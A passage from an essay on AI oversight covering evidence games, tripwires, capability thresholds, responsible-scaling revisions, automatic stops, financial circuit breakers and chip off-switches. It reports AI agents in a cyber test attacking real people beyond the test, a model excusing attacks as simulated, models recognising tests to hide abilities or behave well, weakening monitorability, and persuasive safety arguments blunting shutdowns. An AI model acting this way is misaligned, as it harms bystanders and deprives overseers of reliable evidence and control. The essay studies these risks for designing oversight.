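*Evidence Games* (Hart, Kremer and Perry, 2015) extends this to decisions of degree, such as how much to pay someone. A dean wants to pay a professor what he is worth, and the professor wants as much as possible. Half of all professors have no evidence of their value and are worth 60 on average. A quarter have good news and are worth 90, and a quarter have bad news and are worth 30. Those with bad news keep quiet, so the dean pays 90 for good news and 50 for silence, the average value of those who stay silent. Committing to a pay scale would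 not help him, because to get professors to reveal bad news he would have to pay more for it than for silence, even though professors with no news are worth more. The result requires that every professor wants a higher salary and could reveal all his evidence.

A third option can make commitment valuable again, as Glazer and Rubinstein show with a numerical example, adapted here to AI. Sixty of 100 models have a fault, and only the makers of those 60 have a fault record, which they can show or hide. The regulator can let a model run, order a repair or shut it down, and companies prefer these options in that order. She gains 1 for each sound model she lets run and each faulty one she has repaired. She loses 1 for each faulty model she lets run and each sound one she has repaired, because the repair would spoil it. A shutdown is worth 0. If she makes no commitment and does what seems best,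 the companies hide their records, she orders repairs for every model, and she ends up with 60 minus 40, or 20. If she commits to shutting down every model that comes without a fault record, companies with faulty models show their records to get a repair instead of a shutdown. She then ends up with 60, but she has to shut down 40 models that she knows are sound.

Whether commitment helps her therefore depends on how the persuader can influence her. It helps when he decides which evidence will exist, as the company does by designing a test, and it can help when she has more than two options. It doesn't help when the persuader always wants a yes and is choosing from evidence he already has.

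### Can free information do harm?

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that a coherent decision-maker always prefers to collect free evidence rather than ignore it, which makes restricting one's response to evidence look irrational. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) traces the idea to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson. The proof is that after seeing the evidence, the regulator can still do whatever she would have done without it. Her best choice given each possible result is therefore at least as good as the one she would have made in ignorance, and the same holds on average over all results.

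The persuasion example is consistent with Good's theorem. The regulator made 70 correct decisions whether she used the easy test or ignored it, so the test neither helped nor hurt her. Good compares using a given piece of evidence with ignoring it. The theorem does not cover the choice to commit to a threshold of 0.9, because that commitment changes which evidence the company produces.

A common reply to Good is that his theorem fails when an interested party selects the evidence. Suppose the company uses the stricter test, which one in 21 dangerous systems passes, but secretly runs it 20 times on each system with fresh questions and reports only the best result. About 62% of the dangerous systems now pass at least once. A regulator who thinks each result comes from a single run takes every pass to mean a 0.9 probability that the system is safe. She approves all 30 safe systems and about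 44 dangerous ones, so she decides correctly on only 56 of the 100. She would have done better to ignore the test and stop everything.

However, a regulator who knew about the 20 runs would calculate that a pass meant a probability of only 0.41, stop every system and be right about 70 of them. The selected evidence did harm only because the regulator misread it. Good's theorem assumes that the decision-maker understands how the evidence was produced, and a regulator who doesn't know about the 20 runs lacks that understanding.

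A listener can protect herself without knowing exactly how many tests a persuader has run. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026) study a persuader who publicly announces one test, can secretly run more and discloses only the results that suit him. If he would be tempted to hide results, and the listener is uncertain enough about how many extra tests he can run, he does worse than if he could credibly promise to run only the announced test. A company facing a wary regulator therefore has its own reason to want tests registered in advance. Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that leading medical journals already require this of clinical trials.

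The possibility of outright tampering limits how much any test can show. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* models a listener who cannot tell whether an official report is genuine or dictated by the interested party. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the company, or the AI system itself, has dictated a pass. A pass on the stricter test then supports a probability of only 0.75 instead of 0.9. Even a perfect test would give only 0.81, so no result could meet the 0.9 standard until the chance of tampering fell below about 5%. Past a certain point, a regulator gains more from protecting the report than from improving the test.

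Good's theorem also assumes that she can assign precise probabilities. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the theorem does not extend to people with imprecise beliefs, given plausible theories of how such people should decide. An overseer who could say only that a new kind of AI system is "somewhere between 10% and 60%" likely to be safe would have imprecise beliefs.

Arguments are harder to assess than test results, because nobody can state how often a dangerous system would come with a convincing argument for its safety. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander described this problem in his essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013). He found the fringe historian Immanuel Velikovsky persuasive, then found the rebuttals just as persuasive, then read the replies and changed his mind again. He concluded that in a field where false arguments sounded as good to him as true ones, being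 convinced by an argument was no evidence that it was true, and he should keep his earlier beliefs.

Alexander's conclusion fits Good's theorem. A memo that would be equally convincing whether the system was safe or dangerous is like a test that every system passes, so it should leave the regulator at 0.3. Reading it is harmless if she gives it no weight, but people find it hard to disregard an argument that has convinced them. If an overseer expects to be no better than Hackenburg's participants at telling accurate claims from inaccurate ones, she has a sound reason to decide beforehand not to count arguments she cannot check, and perhaps not to read them.

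Under this policy, she will also dismiss true arguments. Alexander was glad that some people never learn this helplessness, because they discover that something everybody takes for granted is wrong. The policy suits an overseer better than a scientist, since an overseer can refuse to be persuaded by a safety argument today and still have others test its claims. If the system stays off in the meantime, she loses only the benefit of running it during the delay.

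### Keeping to the standard once the reasons seem to have gone

A strict standard improves the test only if the company expects the regulator to keep to it. Suppose the company supplies a poor test anyway, and a pass leaves the probability of safety at 0.6. The regulator announced a standard of 0.9 to get a better test, but it is now too late for that, and on this evidence she would rather let the system run. A company that expects this will ignore her standard from the start.

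If she will judge other systems later, she has an ordinary reason to refuse, because if she gives in, every company will learn that 0.6 is enough. The difficulty is greatest when the decision is the last of its kind, or when so much depends on it that future cases seem unimportant.

The philosopher Gregory Kavka (1983) gave a simple version of this difficulty in *The Toxin Puzzle*. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. If you do intend to drink it, you will be paid by morning, before you are due to drink, and you may then change your mind and keep the money. You may not hire anyone to force you or arrange a penalty for backing out. Kavka argued that you could not win the money, because you know that by the afternoon you will have no reason to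 drink, and you cannot intend to do something you expect to have no reason to do.

In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), Edward McClennen defended *resolute choice*, which means that people adopt the plan that looks best at the outset and then carry it out because it was the plan, without needing anything to bind them to it. He argued that resolute people do better by their own standards than people who have to spend resources on devices to control themselves. The penalty that Tsakas and colleagues describe illustrates his point. A regulator who keeps to 0.9 by resolve alone ends up with 96.7, whereas one who needs the penalty ends up with 70.

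In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), David Gauthier argued that it is rational to continue with a plan as long as you are doing better than if you had never adopted it. By that test you should drink the toxin, because a million dollars and a day's illness are better than neither. Carrying out a threat that has failed to deter anyone does not pass, because it leaves you worse off than if you had never made the threat. The regulator who demands fault records passes when she shuts down a sound model, because without her rule she would have ordered a repair that spoiled it, which is worse for her than a shutdown.

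Michael Bratman, whose work on planning Verbeek follows, doubts that this is reason enough. In *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention* (1998), he objects that an agent can affect only the future. By the afternoon the money is either in the bank or not, and drinking the toxin affects only your health. The regulator is in a similar position. She knows that the model in front of her is sound. Her rule has already brought in 60 fault records, and shutting down this model will not bring in another.

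Bratman thinks people should often stick to a plan under temptation, and his criterion is whether they would later regret abandoning it. Someone who has resolved to drink one glass of wine at dinner will probably regret a second the next day, but someone who decides not to drink the toxin won't regret that decision. This criterion distinguishes cases that Gauthier's test could treat alike. If the three executives at midnight postpone the withdrawal because the hospital contracts suddenly seem very important, they can expect to regret it, but they can expect to be glad if they postpone it because the test software had loaded the wrong model.

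Resolve costs nothing, but a company that wants approval cannot observe it. If the company thinks a resolute regulator is weak, it will give her no better a test than it would give a weak one. Bratman's criterion also does not protect her from a skilled persuader, who can change her forecast of what she will regret just like any other belief. For example, if a memo convinces executives that the model's answers were harmless, they will also believe that they will never regret keeping it running.

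## Tripwires: what sets off the stop

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that he thinks it is possible to build AI safely, but that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This promise depends on what the company's leaders believe, so anyone who keeps them confident, with good arguments or bad ones, also keeps it from taking effect. A tripwire makes the stop depend instead on something people can observe, such as a test score.

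The company with the virus test had a tripwire, but it left too much undecided. The company said what it would measure, but suppose it did not say how many bad answers would count as a failure, or how far below the dangerous level it had set that number to allow for testing errors. Its own engineers ran the test and asked the model to review the results. Its policy didn't cover disputed results, so the executives treated the dispute as a reason to carry on. The people in the room had to settle these questions at midnight, when they had an interest in the answers.

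### An expert adviser on weapons

Most tripwires for AI belong to *if-then commitments*, promises of the form "if a model can do X, safeguards Y must be in place, or work stops". A tripwire defined by what a model can do is called a *capability threshold*. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of if-then commitments in 2023 and later joined Anthropic, explained it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. His main example is a model that could replace an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. The tripwire is the ability to coach a malicious person well enough to give him a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. A developer whose model can do this may deploy it only where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain its weights,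 the numbers that make up a trained model. If the developer cannot meet both conditions, it should not deploy the model or even keep it.

Karnofsky thought people who disagreed about the future could still agree on such a promise. Those who expected dangerous models soon would get safeguards soon, and those who expected none would be agreeing to little more than testing.

Nobody can directly measure how well a model could coach someone to make a weapon. The ideal experiment would give determined amateurs basic equipment and the model, tell them to make and release a weapon, and compare them with a group that had no model. Karnofsky describes tests that people could run instead. Amateurs might attempt laboratory tasks of similar difficulty with a harmless pathogen. A human expert might play the role of a future model over chat, which would show where amateurs need help and supply questions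 for automated tests. The easiest method, and the most common in 2024, was to ask the model questions about biology and chemistry.

A model that fails a simple test, such as a set of textbook questions, probably cannot coach an amateur through the whole job, but a model that passes may or may not be able to. The memo in the virus example, which argued that all the model's answers were already in textbooks, is persuasive because of this uncertainty. Testers can also underrate a model that would do better with different prompts or extra tools, or overrate one that has memorised similar questions. Karnofsky therefore recommends a *buffer*, or safety margin, so that the safeguards are due when tests suggest that the dangerous ability is near, before it is clearly present.

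*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposes five criteria for choosing which AI abilities to test for. The ability should pose a plausible threat to society. The possible damage should be very high, with a real chance of a catastrophe costing over $100 billion or a substantial chance of one costing over $10 billion. Safeguards against it should be difficult to put in place, because a developer can install easy ones without an elaborate promise. The description should be exact enough to guide the design of tests, and the ability should be one that might emerge fairly soon.

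His six candidates included help with weapons, help with cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Another was the ability to make professional persuasion much cheaper, measured for instance in votes changed per dollar. A model that crossed the persuasion threshold would be unusually able to persuade its overseers not to respond.

Karnofsky also suggested pairing each tripwire with a *limit eval*, the hardest test that anyone could in principle run within a year or so. For example, testers could have the model guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making a weapon. A model that passes might still be harmless in the real world, but no practical test could show that. He argues that the developer should then assume a strong possibility of danger and act on it, so that the response to an unclear result is decided in advance.

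Google DeepMind's framework at the time gave the company more discretion. If a model reached a warning level before the safeguards were ready, the company would pause or take other steps, such as introducing more precise tests. Asking for a better test is reasonable if somebody can build it by a fixed date, but without a date the request is a way to avoid pausing.

### When most alarms are false

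If dangerous models are rare, even an accurate tripwire gives mostly false alarms. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 models are dangerous, and a tripwire catches 90% of those and misfires on 5% of the rest. It fires for 9 dangerous models and about 50 harmless ones, so only about 15% of its alarms are real.

An executive who says "this is probably a false alarm" will therefore be right about 85% of the time, but stopping may still be the better choice. If the overseers stop at every alarm, they prevent 9 disasters and make 49.5 needless stops. That is worthwhile if missing a dangerous model does more than 5.5 times (49.5 / 9) as much harm as stopping a harmless one. The ratio is far higher than 5.5 when the danger is an epidemic and a needless stop means a few weeks of lost service.

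The executive's remark was already true when the company wrote its policy, so it adds no new information. It applies equally to the 9 real alarms and the false ones, so overseers who accept it once have no grounds for rejecting it next time and would end up letting all 9 dangerous models run. An objection deserves a hearing if it is specific to the current alarm, such as evidence that the software loaded the wrong model.

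A second test can do more than a debate. If it has the same error rates as the first and its mistakes are independent, 8.1 dangerous models and about 2.5 harmless ones will fail both tests, so a model that fails both is dangerous 77% of the time. However, the second test will miss 0.9 of the dangerous models that the first one caught. The mistakes may well not be independent, since two tests built from the same textbook questions will tend to be wrong about the same models.

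The same arithmetic can show how wide a safety margin should be. Suppose 10 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and a wider margin raises the share of dangerous models caught from 90% to 99% but also raises the share of harmless models that set off a false alarm from 5% to 20%. On average, the tripwire then catches 0.9 more dangerous models and causes 148.5 more needless stops. The wider margin is worth it only if a miss does more than 165 times as much harm as a needless stop.

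Real overseers do not know these rates. To estimate the 90%, they would need a set of models already known to be dangerous, and the figure of 10 in 1,000 is a guess about models that nobody has built. The share of dangerous models will probably rise as models improve. If it reached 100 in 1,000, the original tripwire would give 90 real alarms and 45 false ones. After years of false alarms, people might go on assuming that each new one was probably false long after most alarms had become real.

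### The grey zone

A policy can require a company to stop unless it can show that a model is safe, or allow it to continue unless someone shows that the model is dangerous. Both rules lead to the same decision when the evidence is strong, but when it is weak, the company has to stop under the first rule and can continue under the second.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) took the stricter form. The company promised not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe until it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. In May 2025, the month that version took effect, Anthropic activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. These include tighter security for model weights and filters that block dangerous requests about chemical and biological weapons.

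Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, explains that Anthropic did this because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after extensive work, including a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He calls this situation a "grey zone" and expects Anthropic to be in it for a long time.

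Karnofsky treats the grey zone as an argument against promising to pause unilaterally, because a company that paused there could not convince anyone else that the danger was real, and most people would think it was raising a false alarm. But Anthropic did act in the grey zone, by adding safeguards rather than shutting down. A needless safeguard is much less of a burden than a needless shutdown, so a smaller probability of danger is enough to justify it. A policy could therefore require low-burden safeguards unless a company can prove safety, and require a shutdown only on stronger evidence of danger. It would have to set those levels of evidence in advance, or the overseers would be arguing about them under time pressure.

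### Three years of revisions

Anthropic keeps a changelog of its policy, which began in September 2023. Version 3.4, of July 2026, was still the current one in mid-November. The main changes to the tripwires were these:

| Version | Date | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | October 2024 | The autonomy threshold became a "checkpoint"; a reasoned case replaced fixed tests; the company added a threshold for AI research |
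| 2.1 | March 2025 | The AI-research threshold became two: automating entry-level research, and dramatically accelerating progress |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Complete rewrite, which also dropped the implied promise to pause |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | New wording for the automated-research threshold |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | New wording for the threshold on novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | New wording again for automated research |

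Anthropic's original autonomy threshold concerned "autonomous replication and adaptation", roughly a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help. A model that reached it would automatically have triggered stricter safeguards. From version 2.0 on, reaching it would only prompt more tests and faster preparation, because Anthropic had concluded that these abilities, at the levels it originally considered, did not require ASL-3 safeguards.

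Version 2.0 also replaced the requirement to run tests specified in advance with a requirement to make a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold. Anthropic argued that fixed tests might miss new risks or set off the alarm too early, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. It dropped a fixed sixfold buffer because the science of testing was not yet advanced enough to determine how large a buffer should be. It also allowed six months' worth of improvements to a model between full assessments instead of three, because the shorter interval had led teams to prioritize frequent testing over good testing.

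These are sensible reasons, and some of them rest on things that nobody could have known in 2023. But the changes make the tripwire easier to argue with. Instead of checking a score against a fixed pass mark, overseers have to decide whether they are convinced by a reasoned case, usually written by colleagues who have worked on the model. That case may well contain better evidence than the old test did, but relying on it moves much of the judgment back to the moment when persuasion is strongest.

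Karnofsky says that if Anthropic had then declared that a model had crossed one of the next thresholds, its policy would have required it to pause or slow down alone, which could have been extremely damaging. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lacked the relevant abilities and that the safeguards were on track. He does not think the company made any unreasonable calls, though he took part in those decisions.

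He led the work on version 3.0, and his remedy was to attach weaker consequences to a finding of high risk. He expects people to write more honestly about risk when a bad conclusion no longer triggers a drastic, self-imposed penalty. He may be right, but the change also means that such a finding no longer triggers a stop. A company could instead keep the penalty and have someone who would not bear it measure the risk.

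### Measuring the speed of AI research

The automated-research threshold tested outside measurement in 2026. Anthropic intends it to catch the start of rapid self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Under version 3.4, the company meets the threshold if its models become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. It would also meet the threshold if it were to "observe or expect" AI progress at double the rate expected without much help from AI, and double the fastest rate sustained without such help. In that second case, automation must also plausibly account for much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate progress further.

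Doubling here means two years of progress in one. If models normally improve ninefold in a year by some measure, the doubled rate is 81-fold, because the gains multiply. In the July revision, Anthropic decided that the threshold would not be met if AI greatly sped up progress but other factors slowed it enough to keep the overall rate level. Anthropic conceded in the changelog that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

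In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. The private version of the same report called it "plausible" that the company had exceeded two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read the private version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold.

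Others who read the evidence disagreed about whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. METR's central estimate was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Ajeya Cotra, a METR employee who did not work on the assessment, concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Most of the METR and Anthropic researchers directly involved leaned towards thinking that it had not yet done so by July.

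On November 10, Anthropic stated in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that one day earlier the company had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet it. Both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

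Counting expectations can set off a tripwire earlier, because test scores show that research has sped up only after that research is finished. Anthropic admitted in the filing that it had once failed to notice an acceleration until afterwards. But outsiders cannot check a forecast the way they can check a score. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. An outside evaluator is under less pressure than the company to find that it is below the threshold, but still depends on the company for the data and for permission to publish it.

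Under version 3.4, meeting the threshold calls for security projects, extensive logging and outside review, but does not create an unconditional duty to stop. Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models later that month (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*), but Amodei presents the company's recent steps as voluntary.

### Tripwires based on behaviour

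A tripwire can also depend on what a model has done, such as attacking a real computer system or disabling a log. Overseers can then point to an event instead of arguing about how textbook questions relate to weapons. But the event may itself be the harm they wanted to prevent.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, stopped some of its own work after such an event. In July 2026, AI agents in one of its cybersecurity tests used their internet access to act against real people who had nothing to do with the test. The institute paused its riskiest cyber evaluations and named three improvements it would make before resuming them. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute had made them by October and could restart most of its testing. The pause did not affect the model's customers,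 so the institute did not have to deal with arguments about hospital contracts.

People can still dispute what an event means. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran simulated versions of the test with the model responsible, Anthropic's Mythos 5. It often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of a simulation. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators count bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. After almost any incident in testing, people can say the model thought it was only a test, so a behavioural tripwire should rule out that excuse beforehand.

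A person or a monitor also has to notice the behaviour. AISI built an automated monitor to detect cheating in its tests, revised it several times to reduce false alarms, and estimated how much it missed by running it on cheating that people had found by hand. However, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that allow monitors to catch misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than AISI anticipated.

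### Models that recognise a test

A test used as a tripwire is informative only if the model behaves roughly as it would outside the test. A model that recognises a test could answer badly to hide a dangerous ability, or behave well to hide a bad disposition. Apollo Research (2026), which studies deception by AI systems, warns that such behaviour will become harder to detect, because more capable models should be better at concealing that they have recognised the test.

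Anthropic examined Claude Mythos 5.2's internal workings as well as its words to find out how often the model recognised a test and acted on that. It found signs that this awareness had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of its audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gave little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this awareness changes the model's behaviour.

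The effect on a tripwire could be large and hard to see. Suppose that, in the example with 1,000 models, half of the dangerous models that the tripwire would have caught now recognise the test and pass it. The tripwire would catch 4.5 dangerous models instead of 9, and still misfire on 49.5 harmless ones. The overseers would see about 54 alarms instead of 59, a difference they could easily attribute to chance. About 92% of the alarms would now be false, so the argument for ignoring the tripwire would look stronger even though more dangerous models were getting past it.

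Overseers could decide in advance that passing a test does not count as evidence of safety if the model may have recognised the test. For a model like Mythos 5.2, this rule might exclude a large share of the reassuring results, so the company would need other evidence, such as records of the model's ordinary work. A failed test should still count, because if a model misbehaves even when it recognises that it is being watched, overseers have no reason to expect it to behave better when it isn't.

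## Stops that happen without a fresh decision

Even a well-written tripwire only specifies when to stop. In the virus example, the model failed its test and the policy required its withdrawal, but the executives postponed it. They could do so because the withdrawal depended on somebody giving an order that night. An *automatic response* instead takes effect once a tripwire is crossed, unless someone acts to prevent it.

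The least automatic stops require a person to act, and people can fail to act even when nobody has persuaded them not to. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Perez (2026) describes a man who fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, with his clothing caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. Training and a firm rule may not be enough either. Pilots must abandon a landing if their approach is unstable, but they do so in only about 3% of such approaches.

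In other designs, a person has to act to keep the system going. A dead man's switch brakes a train if the driver lets go of it, and a permit that expires works the same way over a longer period. Suppose the company's model could run only on a permit that lapsed every quarter, and the three executives had to sign a new one after each test. If they postponed the decision, the model would stop when the permit lapsed, so the head of sales would need their signatures to keep it running, and a delay would no longer be enough.

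In the most automatic designs, nobody has to act. Software could read the test score and cut off access to the model within the hour, much as an automatic nuclear retaliation system would launch without a new order.

Persuasion can still affect all three designs:

| Stage | A person must stop the model | Permission expires | Machinery stops the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the trigger | Get the test delayed or made easier | Get the test made easier; delay no longer helps | Get the test delayed or made easier |
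| Reading the result | Raise enough doubt to postpone action | Convince the signatories that the model passed | Influence whoever sets up the automatic scoring |
| Override | Not needed, because inaction is enough | Obtain an emergency extension | Get someone to switch the model back on |
| Rewriting the rule | Weaken the policy | Lengthen the permit or make renewal automatic | Raise the score that counts as a failure |

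With the most automatic design, an interested party has to make its case either before the test, when the company is choosing the pass mark and nobody knows which model will fail, or after the shutdown, when the company is deciding whether to restart the model. Neither discussion has an imminent deadline.

### Circuit breakers

Since 1988, American stock exchanges have had *circuit breakers*, rules that halt trading across the whole market when prices fall by a set amount, without anyone having to decide whether the fall is justified. The exchanges introduced them after the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell 22.6% in one day in October 1987. Under the present rules, trading halts for 15 minutes when the S&P 500, a broader index, falls 7% from the previous day's close. A fall of 13% halts it for another 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% closes the market for the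 day.

The market first reached the 7% level in March 2020, as covid spread, and reached it on four days that month. On March 16 it did so after one second of trading. Each time, the exchanges halted more than 9,000 securities, but a total of about 5,000 options trades still went through during the four halts and had to be cancelled.

The exchanges studied these halts with advisers from trading firms, and their *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) concluded that the halts appeared to have calmed the market. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the exchanges, accepted in its *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2022) that the halts worked as designed and did no apparent harm, but it found the evidence on calming inconclusive. Three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening, which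 left little earlier trading to compare, and prices usually swing less as the morning goes on even without a halt. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that volatility rose immediately after trading resumed, but that the halts also increased purchases of the stocks that had fallen hardest.

A known trigger might also bring on the event it is meant to contain. If traders expect a halt when prices have fallen 7%, those who want to sell may rush to do so at 6%, which economists call the *magnet effect*. In January 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker that paused trading for 15 minutes at 5% and closed the market at 7%. It closed the market on its first day, January 4, and again on January 7, when the trading day lasted less than half an hour. The Chinese regulator suspended the rule that night. An advisory subcommittee to the SEC later cited evidence that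 selling had intensified as Chinese prices neared the 7% threshold, and recommended raising the first American threshold to 10%.

The American halts of March 2020 are evidence against a magnet effect. On March 11 the index fell 6.07% and recovered without reaching 7%, and on March 16 it fell 12.18% without reaching 13%. The MWCB Working Group therefore found no sign of a magnet effect at either level, and drew no conclusion about 20%. WFE, the international trade body for stock exchanges, found that traders tended to trade less aggressively just before the halts. Both studies come from the industry that runs the circuit breakers, and there were only four days of halts. One plausible reason for the difference from China is that the threshold for closing the market there was only two percentage points beyond the threshold for a short pause, compared with thirteen in the United States.

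Trading has stopped on all five days when the American market reached a trigger. People argued about the triggers between crises, and those arguments led to repeated changes. The original triggers were falls of 250 and 400 points in the Dow, which amounted to 12% and 19% in 1988. By 1996 the Dow had risen so much that 250 points was only 4.5%. The exchanges raised the triggers the next year, but not by enough. That October they halted trading after a 4.5% fall, which SEC staff later concluded was too small to justify a halt. The exchanges then changed the triggers to 10%, 20% and 30%. These proved too high in May 2010, when the market fell 9% and rebounded within minutes without setting off a halt, so in 2012 the exchanges lowered them to the present figures.

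A fixed trigger for AI can go out of date in the same way. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on models trained with more than 10^25 calculations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that the computing power used to train leading models has doubled about every six months. At that rate, a threshold set at the size of today's largest training run would be one sixteenth the size of the largest run in two years.

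Stock market circuit breakers have two advantages that a stop for AI would probably lack. Anyone can see the level of the S&P 500, so traders can't dispute it, whereas a model's ability to help make a virus has to be estimated, and people can dispute the estimate. A 15-minute halt also ends automatically, so traders lose little by waiting. A company that withdraws a model with no return date gives its customers far more reason to fight the decision.

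### Banks that supervisors must close

In 1991, Congress made much of the official response to failing banks mandatory, even though a bank's health, like the danger of an AI model, has to be estimated. It did so because supervisors had used their discretion during the 1980s to let hundreds of insolvent savings and loan associations, which mainly made home loans, stay open in the hope that they would recover. Many lost still more money, and taxpayers paid much of the bill.

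Interested parties had encouraged the delay. In 1987, five senators who had received campaign money from Charles Keating met with the regulators who were examining his savings and loan, Lincoln Savings. The examiners recommended seizing it that year, but their superiors in Washington left it open until 1989. Its failure cost the public more than $2 billion.

The 1991 law introduced *prompt corrective action*, which ties the supervisor's response to a bank's capital, roughly the amount by which its assets exceed its debts. A bank with too little capital has to submit a plan for raising more and faces limits on its growth. If its capital falls to 2% of its assets, the supervisor has 90 days to put it into receivership or conservatorship, or to document why some other action would be better. The supervisor can no longer keep the bank open by doing nothing.

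The 2008 financial crisis showed that the triggers came too late. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2011 that every bank that had entered the procedure for lack of capital since 2008 and later failed still cost the deposit insurance fund money. Relative to the banks' size, these losses were about as large as those at failed banks that had never gone through the procedure. Capital falls only once a bank admits its loans have gone bad, and examiners had often seen other warning signs earlier. The auditors recommended that regulators consider adding triggers based on those signs.

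Banks could also influence how supervisors applied the trigger. In May 2008, a federal supervisor let the Californian lender IndyMac count $18 million it had just received as if it had arrived by the end of March. This kept IndyMac in the top capital category on paper, as the Treasury's inspector general later reported. The bank failed in July. The mandatory response could not take effect while IndyMac was officially healthy. A rule that shuts down or restricts an AI based on a test score would have the same weakness if the company's staff could adjust the score afterward.

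### Chips that need permission to run

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes AI chips that stop working properly unless their permission to run is renewed. Each chip would contain thousands of small circuits called security blocks. A block generates a random number and sends it to whoever has the authority to approve the chip's use, who can reply with a digitally signed licence that works only for that number. The block checks the signature and adds a fixed amount to its allowance, then subtracts one for every operation it performs. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops doing a small but essential job, such as routing data, and the chip no longer works properly.

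Petrie chose a dead man's switch because no off signal can reliably reach a chip in an unknown place with no internet connection. Ten thousand security blocks would take up only about 0.5% of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a similar scheme called offline licensing, in which chips receive a limited budget of calculations. Governments or an international body could pause large AI projects by refusing to renew the budget, even after the chips were sold.

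The security blocks count a chip's operations but cannot detect whether it is working on virology or hospital rotas. The authoriser would have to judge the danger. Petrie suggests that the authoriser might be a national regulator or a group of countries, but does not specify how it would make that judgement. Interested parties would therefore direct their arguments at the authoriser.

Routine renewal could also defeat the purpose of expiring licences. If licences lasted a day, a security block would need more than 1,800 of them over five years, and no committee would deliberate over each one. The authoriser would probably have a computer issue them. The chips would then run until a person told that computer to stop, which the design was meant to avoid. To prevent this, the authoriser could require new evidence at set intervals, such as a passed test every quarter, and program the computer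 to stop issuing licences without it.

Such chips exist only as designs. Ansari assessed 20 ways of governing AI through hardware and put embedded off-switches among those that still require research and development, meaning they are technically plausible but have no working prototype. One estimate that Ansari cites is that on-chip controls would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to reach enough of the chips in use, or five and a half to eight years in all. Cloud companies can already cut off a customer's access to computing power, and often do, but somebody has to decide to do it, and it does not affect chips that an AI company owns and runs itself.

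A company that wants permission to expire could already use ordinary software, such as access keys for the model's servers that lapse every quarter. This would be a much weaker barrier than Petrie's chips, because the company's own engineers could extend the keys. But someone would have to extend them deliberately, and could leave a record of it.

### An AI that wants to be shut down

Conitzer proposes giving an AI shutdown as its primary goal and useful work as its secondary goal. The developers would put the AI inside two layers of containment, the outer one as strong as possible and the inner one deliberately weak, with an off switch between them. A weak system could not get out of the inner layer, so it would do useful work instead. A system with dangerous abilities would get out, press the switch and shut itself down.

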